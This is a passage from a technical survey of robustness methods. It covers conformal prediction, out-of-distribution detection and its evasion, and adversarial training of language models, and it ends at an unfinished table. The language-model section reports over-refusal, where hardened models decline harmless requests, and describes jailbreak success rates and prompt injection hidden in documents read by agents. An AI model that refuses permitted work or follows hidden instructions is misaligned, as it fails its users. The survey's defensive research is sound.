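Prediction sets can grow much larger when the new conditions were rare in the calibration data. If only one of the 99 calibration signs was foggy and fog made up 1% of the city's signs, each foggy sign would have a weight of 50. A new foggy sign would then carry a third of the total weight, so the calibration signs together could not reach 90%. The method would have to list every label, which means all 41 in the system that Mishra and colleagues built. Developers also have to estimate the weights, usually from unlabelled images, and errors in the weights can lower coverage. The weights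 do not correct for changes in the relationship between images and labels, as when the same sign has a different meaning across a border.

### When someone attacks the input

An attack can raise the score of the correct label on the new sign without changing the calibration scores. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with first demonstrating, in 2022, the loss of coverage under ℓ2 attacks. Their solution, randomized smoothed conformal prediction, averages each score over many noisy copies of the image.

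An attack of length r can raise Φ⁻¹ of the average score by at most r/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Raising the threshold by the same amount on that scale restores the guarantee. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a threshold of 0.85 becomes Φ(1.04 + 0.5) = 0.94, so a label needs an average share of only 6%, instead of 15%, to enter the set. A sign with average shares of 80%, 12% and 8% would get three labels instead of one. Yan and colleagues later found ways to make these sets much smaller without losing coverage.

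The method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) runs the network on a single noisy copy of each image instead of many, and puts the safety margin on coverage instead of on the scores. For the same σ and r, an attack could lower coverage from 96.3% to 90% at worst. The developer can therefore aim for 96.3% on clean images, which means using the 97th smallest of the 99 scores instead of the 90th. In a test on CIFAR-10, ordinary conformal prediction lost its coverage under PGD, while this method and an earlier smoothing method kept theirs.

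An attacker can make prediction sets useless even when their coverage is guaranteed. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack that searches for the image change that adds the most labels to the set. Counting labels gives no gradient, so the attack uses a smooth approximation of the count. A set that grows from one label to twenty may still contain "stop", but a car cannot act on it, and a reviewer would have to examine the sign. This has the same effect as flooding reviewers with uncertain cases, so a test of a robust method should report both the size and the coverage of its sets under attack.

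## Detecting unfamiliar inputs, with and without an attacker

A prediction set contains only labels from the model's own list, so no set can be right for the shop's blue board. The system needs a detector that decides whether an input belongs to any known class. Adversarial training with a large budget makes unfamiliar images harder to detect, at least in the ImageNet networks that researchers have compared most closely. A very small ℓ2 budget makes little difference. Detectors are also easy to attack, because changing each pixel by one brightness level can make unfamiliar images look more familiar than images from the known classes. Training on outliers altered by an attack can help, as can proving a limit on the detector's score, but both protect only against small changes.

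### Four ways to score an input

A detector computes a score S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) is at least λ, the system accepts the input as familiar and uses the classifier's answer. Otherwise it raises an alarm. Most of the detectors discussed here are post hoc, meaning they work on a trained classifier without retraining it.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which is the softmax confidence under another name:

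S(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Its weakness is that logits of 5, 2 and 1 get the same score as −5, −8 and −9, although the second set might come from an image in which the network found almost nothing it recognised. The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits:

S(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k. The score is 5.07 for the first set of logits and −4.93 for the second, so a threshold of 0 would accept one and reject the other.

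Two other scores use the features, which are the signals that enter the network's last layer. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features h lie from the average features μₖ of the nearest class:

S(x) = −minₖ (h − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

The matrix Σ describes how much the features vary within a class, and its inverse gives less weight to differences in features that vary more. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4, another has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. A difference of 1 from the class mean adds 0.25 to the distance for the first feature but 4 for the second, because training images rarely differ that much in the second.

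The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It is the distance to the k-th closest training image, with a minus sign:

S(x) = −‖h − h₍ₖ₎‖

Using the 50th or 100th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from making a strange input look familiar. All four scores depend on what the classifier has learned. If the network gives the blue board nearly the same features as a real direction sign, none of the scores will flag it.

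### Setting a threshold and measuring errors

Suppose a developer tests an MSP detector on 100 familiar road signs and 40 unfamiliar shop boards. With a threshold of 0.62, the detector accepts every input that scores at least 0.62, which includes 95 of the signs and 14 of the boards. Its false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is therefore 14 out of 40, or 35%. A "positive" here is an input the detector accepts as familiar, so a lower FPR95 is better.

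FPR95 describes a detector at one threshold. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, summarizes its performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If four familiar signs score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.55, and three unfamiliar boards score 0.89, 0.60 and 0.40, the sign scores higher in 9 of the 12 sign-board pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

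The usefulness of an alarm depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which neither measure reflects. If the camera picks up 9,900 signs and 100 boards, the detector above raises 495 false alarms and 65 correct ones, and it misses 35 boards. Nearly nine in ten alarms are false, which affects how the system should respond to an alarm.

### Detection after adversarial training

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on unattacked images, using 56 ImageNet networks, all ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. The unfamiliar images came from eight datasets and included ImageNet-like images of other classes; plants, animals and textures; handwritten digits and clothing; and synthetic images that imitate problems such as a failed sensor.

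The table shows the networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets, given in brightness levels out of 255. Both detection measures are averages over all the detectors and datasets.

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.8% | 87.3% | 48.4% |
| 1 | 72.1% | 85.9% | 53.0% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 80.3% | 65.5% |
| 8 | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |

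Detection got worse with every increase in the budget, and the network trained with a budget of 8 had the lowest average AUROC of all 56. ℓ2 budgets up to 0.1 changed the AUROC by at most about half a point. An ℓ2 budget of 1 lowered it by 3 points, and a budget of 5 lowered it by 14.

Part of the decline comes from the hardened networks' extra mistakes. A network tends to have low confidence when it misclassifies a familiar image, so an MSP detector easily takes that image for an unfamiliar one. Across the 56 networks, MSP averaged an AUROC of 90.7% when Krumpl and colleagues counted only correctly classified familiar images, and 67.7% when they counted only misclassified ones. If those two figures applied to every network, the fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 54.6% would lower the AUROC by about 5 points. The average over all detectors fell by 18 points, so mistakes on familiar images probably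 account for only a small part of the decline.

Lower confidence alone would not explain the rest either. Adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits, but if it lowered every image's confidence by the same rule, familiar and unfamiliar images would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change. The order could change if adversarial training lowers confidence more for some familiar images than for others, as in the two-image example based on Ledda and colleagues' theory.

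Among networks no more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, most of them adversarially trained, the more accurate ones tended to detect unfamiliar inputs better. The Spearman rank correlation was 0.38, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. Among networks more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, there was almost no relationship (−0.08). The most accurate network, trained with the modern TorchVision 2 recipe, had 80.9% accuracy but an average AUROC of only 74.3%, about the same as the network adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5. Training methods other than adversarial training can therefore damage detection too, and clean accuracy is a poor guide to how well a network detects unfamiliar inputs.

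### The choice of detector

Detectors differ widely around those averages. Krumpl and colleagues attributed 34% of the variation in AUROC to the kind of unfamiliar image, 21% to the particular pairing of network and detector, 10% to the network alone and 7% to the detector alone. When they left out the datasets most similar to ImageNet, on which every detector struggled, the pairing's share rose to about a third.

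ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score, shows why the pairing of detector and network matters. It wrongly accepted 16.75% of the images in a dataset of plants and animals when used with the ordinary ResNet-50, but 88.55% with the TorchVision 2 network. The TorchVision 2 recipe squeezes the features into a narrower range, which removes most of the large values that ReAct relies on.

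Among the less accurate networks, confidence-based scores worsened more as accuracy fell than scores based on distances between features. A developer with a hardened network might therefore start with nearest neighbours or with GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers. GRAM did equally well on correctly and incorrectly classified images, with an AUROC of 89.7% for both. These are tendencies, so the developer would still have to test the chosen method on their own network.

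Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, found the same dependence with other architectures. With a ResNet-50, the nearest-neighbour detector made the wrong decision on about 70% of images and MSP on 32%. With SENet154, the nearest-neighbour detector did slightly better than MSP, at about 25% against 29%.

Zhu and colleagues argue instead that a detector should accept an image only if the classifier gets it right, so accepting a misclassified stop sign is as much an error as accepting a shop board. This choice can change which detector ranks higher. On a ResNet-50, MSP's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, when all familiar images counted as acceptable, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

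By this stricter measure, too, light adversarial training had little effect on detection and strong training harmed it. MSP's error rate was 15.32% higher for a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 1 than for an ordinary one. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, AUROC fell by only 3 points at the same budget. The measures are not directly comparable, and half of Zhu and colleagues' test sets consisted of familiar classes, including corrupted and stylised pictures. An adversarially trained network misclassifies more of those, so its detector has to reject more images.

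The stricter measure is closer to what matters for a car, since acting on a misread sign is dangerous whether or not the sign was familiar. It is less suited to testing whether a network recognises new classes, because it mixes two different abilities.

### Robust models that improve detection

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their method, PRO, relies on the observation that small changes to an image usually lower the score more when the image is unfamiliar. PRO therefore attacks every input itself and uses the lowest score it finds:

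S*(x) = min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of S(x + δ)

In practice, the search takes a few PGD-style steps towards a lower score and keeps the lowest score it finds. Suppose that it reduces the confidence score for a stop sign from 95% to 92% and for the blue board from 89% to 60%. A threshold of 80% would wrongly accept the board before the search and correctly reject it afterwards.

Chen and colleagues reason that robust networks should help because adversarial training limits the cross-entropy loss on attacked familiar images. If the average loss under the worst attack is at most E, the average confidence under the worst attack on confidence is at least exp(−E). A loss of 0.7 therefore guarantees an average confidence of at least about 50%. This bound limits how far familiar images' scores can fall, but it doesn't show that unfamiliar images' scores will fall further. If adversarial training makes the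 network equally stable around shop boards, PRO gains nothing from it.

The table compares an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a robust one on six sets of unfamiliar images. GEN is a variant of entropy computed from the largest softmax probabilities, and ViM combines features with logits. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

| Detector | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 37.2% / 89.8% | 32.9% / 91.6% |
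| MSP with PRO | 31.4% / 90.1% | 26.4% / 91.6% |
| GEN | 41.0% / 90.3% | 42.9% / 92.1% |
| GEN with PRO | 29.6% / 91.8% | 19.8% / 95.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 27.5% / 92.2% | 30.0% / 93.3% |
| ViM | 31.7% / 91.9% | 54.9% / 88.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 38.1% / 87.9% | 66.8% / 74.9% |

GEN with PRO was clearly the best detector on the robust network, though nearest neighbours did slightly better than it on the ordinary network. The Mahalanobis and ViM detectors did much worse on the robust network than on the ordinary one, so even here the benefit of a robust network depended on which detector was used with it.

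These results need not contradict those of Krumpl and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of robustness. Chen and colleagues call their robust network adversarially trained, but they chose it, like most of their robust models, from the RobustBench ranking for common corruptions. It came from research on compressing networks and was notable for its high accuracy on noisy, blurred and foggy images. Krumpl and colleagues also found that some training for robustness to such corruptions is harmless or slightly helpful. Their AugMix network had an average AUROC of 89.7%, the highest among the augmented networks and a little above the 88.9% of the network trained with a budget of zero.

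PRO was also less effective on datasets with more classes. Its advantage was small on CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet it did worse than detectors that modify the network's features. With more classes, small changes to a familiar image shift the network's confidence more, which removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images that PRO depends on. Two robust ImageNet networks made softmax-based detection worse. One of them, trained with NoisyMix, also scored below its group's average in Krumpl and colleagues' tests.

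The studies are therefore compatible. Training for robustness to corruption can improve detection on small images with a suitable detector, while strong adversarial training harms average detection on ImageNet. Neither tested PRO on networks adversarially trained with a range of perturbation budgets, which would directly test Chen and colleagues' theory.

### Hiding an unfamiliar image

An attacker can target the detector as easily as the classifier. They can make a shop board or a fake sign pass as familiar, or make genuine signs look unfamiliar so that the car keeps raising alarms. Both attacks use the gradient of S(x) with respect to the pixels, the first to raise S(x) and the second to lower it.

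Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, showed that even the strongest detectors of the time were vulnerable. The task was to tell familiar CIFAR-100 images from unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images, which look similar and differ only in the objects they show. A large vision transformer, pretrained on a bigger dataset and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, reached an AUROC of almost 98% with the Mahalanobis score, compared with about 96% for people.

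Fort then changed 128 unfamiliar images over 30 small steps to make them look familiar. The table gives the AUROC before the attack and after pixels had changed by up to 1/255. The last row uses CLIP with the names of both the familiar and unfamiliar classes.

| Detector | No attack | Attack of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
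| CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |

An AUROC below 50% means an attacked unfamiliar image usually scores as more familiar than a genuinely familiar one. No threshold, however strict, can then separate the two properly.

The relative Mahalanobis score held up best. It subtracts the image's distance from the training data as a whole:

relative distance to class k = distance to class k − distance to all classes together

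An attack that moves the features towards the middle of the training data shortens both distances, so the difference between them changes less. This may be why the relative score is more stable, though Fort's experiment does not isolate the cause. Averaging the scores of several networks also helped, even when the attack targeted the average, and it worked well with the relative score.

Image size probably contributed to the weakness. The transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged each CIFAR image from 3,072 values to 442,368, which gives an attacker far more values to change slightly in a harmful direction. Fort found that detectors working at lower resolution were more robust.

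None of these networks had adversarial training, so the experiment does not show how much it would have helped. But standard adversarial training includes no unfamiliar images. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which defences that protected familiar images still struggled with attacked unfamiliar ones.

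### Using a detector to catch attacks

Developers sometimes hope that a detector of unfamiliar inputs will also flag adversarial examples. An attacked stop sign still belongs to a known class, but the attack may leave unusual traces in the features. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only the classifier, then measured how well each of 16 post-hoc detectors separated attacked images from clean ones.

The table gives the AUROC of five detectors for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The patch attack ran PGD on a randomly placed square of 60 by 60 pixels, with no limit on how much the pixels could change, so it is the most like a sticker of the four attacks. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label.

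| Detector | PGD, 4/255 | PGD on a patch | One-step attack, 4/255 | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.08% | 22.21% | 70.45% | 60.76% |
| Energy | 0.12% | 10.64% | 74.42% | 63.79% |
| Nearest neighbours | 55.74% | 48.40% | 68.43% | 58.09% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95% | 89.98% | 52.93% | 49.18% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23% | 50.99% | 73.33% | 65.11% |

The energy detector scored PGD images as extremely familiar, while the Mahalanobis detector scored them as extremely unfamiliar. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so it probably produces a very large logit for the wrong class, which raises the energy score. The same process may push the features far outside their normal range, where the Mahalanobis detector can detect them. DeepFool stops soon after the label changes, so it leaves a smaller change to detect. The Mahalanobis detector's near-perfect result against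 PGD is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects other attacks. Even against PGD, its AUROC was only 84.48% on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network.

These attacks also were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about it can search for a change that fools the classifier while keeping the detector's score high. Fort had already pushed the Mahalanobis score below 50% by attacking it directly, on a different network and dataset. Lorenz and colleagues recommend that developers test first with strong standard attacks on realistic datasets and eventually with attacks adapted to the detector.

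### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Rejecting an attacked image sounds easier than classifying it correctly. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two problems are closely linked. Suppose that a system answers a clean image x correctly, and that for every change up to ε it either gives the same correct answer or rejects the image. One can then build a classifier that is right for every change up to ε/2, without rejecting anything:

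1. Take the possibly attacked image x′, which lies within ε/2 of x.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts.
3. Return the system's answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because x is within range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x, so the image is at most ε from x. The system never mislabels an image it accepts within that distance, so the label it gives this image must be correct.

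The reduction also works in reverse. A system can use a classifier that is right for every change up to ε/2, and reject any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2. It accepts the clean image x, because everything within ε/2 of x has the same label. If an attacked image at distance ε from x has a wrong label, the system rejects it, because the point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both and has the correct label.

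This gives a way to check ambitious claims. If a detector lets a CIFAR-10 system handle 90% of images safely under ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, then by Tramèr's argument a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 must exist. The leading network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy, so such a claim would imply a large advance in classification. A weak attack in the detector's evaluation would be a more likely explanation for the reported result.

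The argument does not rule out a real advance in detection. Step 2 requires searching an astronomical number of images, so a practical detector could exist even if nobody could run the corresponding classifier. The reduction also covers only altered images of familiar classes, not a disguised shop board. Resisting that disguise is still a robust classification problem, with "familiar" and "unfamiliar" as the two classes.

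### Training on attacked outliers

A developer can teach the network directly to stay uncertain about attacked unfamiliar images. This requires a collection of outliers, which are images that belong to none of the classes. Methods such as ALOE combine ordinary adversarial training with a second term for the outliers:

E over familiar images of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ] + w · E over outliers of [ max over δ of L(o + δ, u) ]

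The target u gives every class the same probability, and w is the weight of the second term. The inner maximum finds the change that makes the network most confident about the outlier o, and training then lowers that confidence. For a road-sign system with 41 classes, the ideal output for an attacked shop board would be a probability of about 2.4% for each class.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the method's results depend strongly on how closely the collected outliers resemble those met in use. Training on pictures of furniture may do little to help a network detect shop boards, which share colours and lettering with real signs. ATOM therefore selects the outliers that are hardest for the current network to detect. RODEO, from 2024, uses a text-to-image model to create varied outliers that resemble the familiar classes without belonging to them. HALO, from 2025, adapts the TRADES loss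 to detection so that developers can balance performance on clean images against stability under attack.

These methods have been tested mostly on small images. Lorenz and colleagues list tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and similar datasets, and also on German traffic signs for ALOE, and they say the methods require a lot of computation. Such training is also less convenient than using a post-hoc detector, because it changes the classifier itself and may lower its accuracy on clean inputs.

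Sharpness-aware training minimises the loss under the small change to the weights that raises it most, which favours networks whose behaviour changes little when their weights do. Krumpl and colleagues ran a follow-up test of four transformers, one of them trained this way. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The test used clean images, and its small size makes it weak evidence about sharpness-aware training in particular.

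### Limits that an attacker cannot exceed

Testing a detector against attacks can always miss a stronger one, so some methods prove a bound on its confidence score under attack. Randomized smoothing can provide this bound in the same way it does for conformal scores.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average confidence over the noisy copies is 90% for a stop sign and 40% for a shop board. An attack with an ℓ2 length of 0.25 can lower the sign's confidence to 78% at worst and raise the board's to 60% at most, so a threshold of 70% guarantees that the sign is still accepted and the board still rejected. At a length of 0.5, the limits become 61% and 77%, and no threshold can guarantee both decisions.

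Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use interval bound propagation to limit confidence under ℓ∞ changes. The method starts with the range of values that the budget allows for each pixel, calculates the resulting range for every signal in the next layer, and continues through the network to the logits. Suppose an outlier's logits are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and each can move by at most 0.3. The first class's confidence is highest when the logits are 1.3, 0.5 and 0.3, so it can rise from 40% to no more than 55%.

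Training can then lower this limit on confidence for outliers, rather than only the confidence that a particular attack reaches. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones because the method treats signals as if they could all reach their extremes at once. The excess grows from layer to layer, so large networks are hard to certify and the method works better with small perturbation budgets.

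A later method by the same researchers reduces the cost to the classifier. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2022) leaves the job of classification to an ordinary network and certifies only a separate, simpler one that estimates the probability q that an image is familiar. The final share for each of K classes is

q · (classifier's share) + (1 − q)/K

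If the second network's q provably stays below 20% for every change to a shop board within the attack budget, no such attack can raise the confidence in any of the 41 signs above 22%, whatever the large network outputs. The combination ranks the classes in the same order as the ordinary classifier, so it gives the same answers.

Such guarantees apply one image at a time. Developers can certify that confidence stays low around each outlier in a test set, but this doesn't cover a new shop board that looks different. The blue board that Mishra and colleagues filmed received 89% confidence without any attack. A proof that small changes cannot raise an unfamiliar image's score much is useful only if the score is already low.

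## Language models

Adversarial training usually aims to make a language model refuse harmful requests however they are worded, whereas it aims to make an image classifier keep the right label when someone alters the image. Models trained this way resist many attacks, but they often refuse harmless requests too, and natural-sounding prompts still get past most of them.

### No budget and no label

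Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. A language model splits text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that gradients cannot pass through the splitting step, so attacks like PGD cannot produce altered text directly. Counting altered words also wouldn't be a sensible way to limit an attack, because deleting "not" from "do not take with alcohol" reverses the advice, while a translation changes every word and keeps the meaning.

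Language models have no fixed list of labels, since a request can have many good answers. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the goal as safe output for any prompt. Researchers measure the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. A model that refuses everything would score a perfect 0%, so researchers must also count refusals of harmless requests.

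### Training on prompts and activations

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal.
2. Search for a change to the request that makes the harmful answer more likely.
3. Update the weights so that, with this change in place, the harmful answer becomes less likely and the refusal more likely.
4. Mix in ordinary conversations, and penalise the model for answering them differently from before.

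In symbols, with x for the request and δ for the change, the loss is

log P(harmful answer | x + δ) − log P(refusal | x + δ) + λ · (change on ordinary conversations)

The first two terms add up to 0.7 if the harmful answer has a probability of 20% and the refusal 10%, and to −4.5 if those probabilities are 1% and 90%.

The methods differ mainly in where they make the change in step 2. Some write real text, which is slow. According to *MixAT* (2025), training a model with 7 billion weights against optimised strings of characters takes more than 100 GPU-hours. Others alter the embeddings, where PGD works as it does on pixels. This takes much less compute, but most altered embeddings match no real text, so the model may train on inputs that no attacker could type and miss some that an attacker could. *MixAT* combines the two by rewording the request and then altering the embeddings of the new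 wording.

Latent adversarial training alters activations, the signals deeper in the network. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) add a vector to the activations at four layers, only at the positions of the request. They use PGD to find the vectors that most favour the harmful answer. Deeper layers represent more abstract features, so one change might stand in for many different wordings. On Meta's Llama 2, the method needed about one seven-hundredth of the computation of training on optimised strings.

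These methods have a numerical budget, but it has no clear meaning in words. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for example, limits each vector to an ℓ2 length of 6, and nobody can list the texts within that limit. Hu and colleagues dropped the length limit and restricted the attack only by its number of steps.

### Refusals and general ability

Hu and colleagues compared several hardened versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table gives the success rates of two individual attacks, and the success rate when the best of five attacks is used for each request. XSTest contains safe requests that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

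| Where training makes the change | Optimised strings | Natural-sounding prompts | Best of five attacks | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Embeddings | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Activations | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| Text and embeddings (MixAT) | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Varied prompts and embeddings (DAT) | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

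In all four hardened versions, the share of harmless requests answered fell by about 20 points, while general-knowledge scores fell by less than 3. Multiple-choice tests such as MMLU can miss other losses. In *MixAT*'s own tests of Llama 3, its method cut the MMLU score by under 2 points but cut the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversational answers, from 73.3 to 55.6.

The size of the side effect also depends on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their hardened Llama 3 still answered 99.8% of harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of harmful ones. On XSTest, Hu and colleagues found a clear drop in a published model from the same project. *MixAT* also found a drop, from 98.0% to 63.6%, but its starting figure was much higher than Hu and colleagues', which suggests that the two studies scored XSTest differently.

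Language models can be safe without over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation (−0.03) between a model's rate and how often it complied with harmful requests. The models that refused too much seemed to react to surface signals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, similarly found that models' internal representations fail to separate malicious requests from harmless ones that resemble them. The word "kill" then acts as a spurious feature, leading models to refuse harmless requests that contain it.

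Better training attacks can make a model both more resistant to attack and less likely to refuse harmless requests. When Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, was trained on embedding attacks alone, it answered 50.0% of the harmless requests in XSTest, and at least one attack succeeded on 67.5% of harmful requests. *MixAT* added reworded requests to the training, which raised the first figure to 74.0% and lowered the second to 15.0%. The original model had answered 98.8% of the harmless requests, so *MixAT* still substantially increased refusals.

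### New wordings, languages and lengths

Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to a gap between the prompts used in training and those that people might write. Their method, DAT, has another language model write 1,000 varied prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective, and applies embedding attacks to them. As the number of prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, the success rate of natural-sounding attacks fell from 54% to 22%, while the model answered about as many harmless requests.

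They also prove that the average loss under attack differs by at most 2Mε between generated and real prompts, where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how far the generator's prompts differ from real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the difference is at most 1. Nobody has measured ε, so the formula gives no actual guarantee. The natural-sounding test prompts came from the same kind of generator as DAT's training prompts, so the improvement may be smaller against prompts that people write.

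There is little evidence on whether hardening carries over from one language to another. Hu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model may refuse a request and then answer a translation of it, but none of their five attacks used translation.

The results for length are a little better. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments in which the length of added string a model could resist grew with the square of the length used in training. Sheshadri and colleagues also tested an attack that combined long prompts full of example exchanges with an optimised string, and its success rate on Llama 3 fell from 16.5% to zero after adversarial training. But Hu and colleagues trained on sequences of at most 128 tokens, so it is uncertain how well such training protects a model late in a long conversation.

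Hardening carried over better to new domains in work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads for an honest user. The goal is close to that of an image classifier, since the model should give the same answer as it would without the hidden instructions. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) run the original model on the clean document and train the new model to respond the same way to the attacked version. They generate the attacks as text, with up to 240 attempts per example, and report that a faster version using embeddings was not effective.

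The training examples were single instructions, but the protection extended to agents that use tools over several steps. On AgentDojo, which tests such agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of cases against a hardened model with 27 billion weights, compared with 81.3% for the original and 78.8% for an earlier defence. Average scores on six tests of ordinary ability stayed at about 89%. The hardened model also did as well as the original on tasks where a document should change what the agent does next, so it had not learned to ignore documents.

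Many findings about image classifiers have not been tested in language models. Image researchers varied the perturbation budget in adversarial training and measured how well the classifiers handled noise, blur and fog. No similar experiment seems to have tested whether adversarially trained language models cope better with typing errors, dialect or faulty transcripts. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) proposes latent adversarial training to handle ordinary rewording, which would be a natural place to start. Researchers have flipped bits in ordinary language models, but apparently not in adversarially trained ones.

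### Measuring uncertainty in generated text

A language model gives each token a probability, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model names the capital of Australia with the three tokens "It is Canberra", at probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.41. Longer answers have lower products even when they are correct, so researchers often use the geometric mean, which is 0.74 here.

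Most of the uncertainty in this example is about the first word, because the model could equally well have begun with "The". Token probabilities therefore mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about facts. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found a correlation of about zero between the entropy of the words and uncertainty about the question itself, until a calibration step related the two.

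One can also ask the model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that users see this stated confidence and not the token probabilities, but that it changes with the phrasing of the question. Stated confidence and token probabilities are related but not interchangeable. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), they were positively correlated in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt. An entropy measure was more weakly related to stated confidence, often in the opposite direction from the one expected.

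Semantic entropy removes the doubt about wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied it to false answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). It works as follows:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A second model can check whether each answer implies the other.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ q log₂ q, where q is the share of answers in each group.

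Suppose five samples are "Canberra", "It is Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "It is Sydney". Grouped by meaning, they have shares of 60% and 40%, so the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. Counting each wording separately would raise the entropy to 2.32 bits, the maximum for five samples according to *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026). If all five answers named Canberra, the semantic entropy would be zero.

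It would also be zero if all five named Sydney, because the method detects disagreement between answers, not whether they are wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 58%, little better than guessing.

Calibration is even harder to measure for long answers. A page of text may contain twenty claims, some right and some wrong, so it is not obvious what counts as "the answer" or as "correct". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this problem unsolved, but they point out that calibration is easy to measure on multiple-choice, mathematics and coding tests. Yet none of the nine recent model reports they reviewed, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives any calibration results.

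### Confidence after later training

A language model first learns to predict text, then usually goes through up to three more stages. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation teaches it to favour better answers over worse ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards answers that pass an automatic check.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 22,267 factual questions to test a version of Llama 3.1 after each stage. They called an answer confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

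| Last training stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
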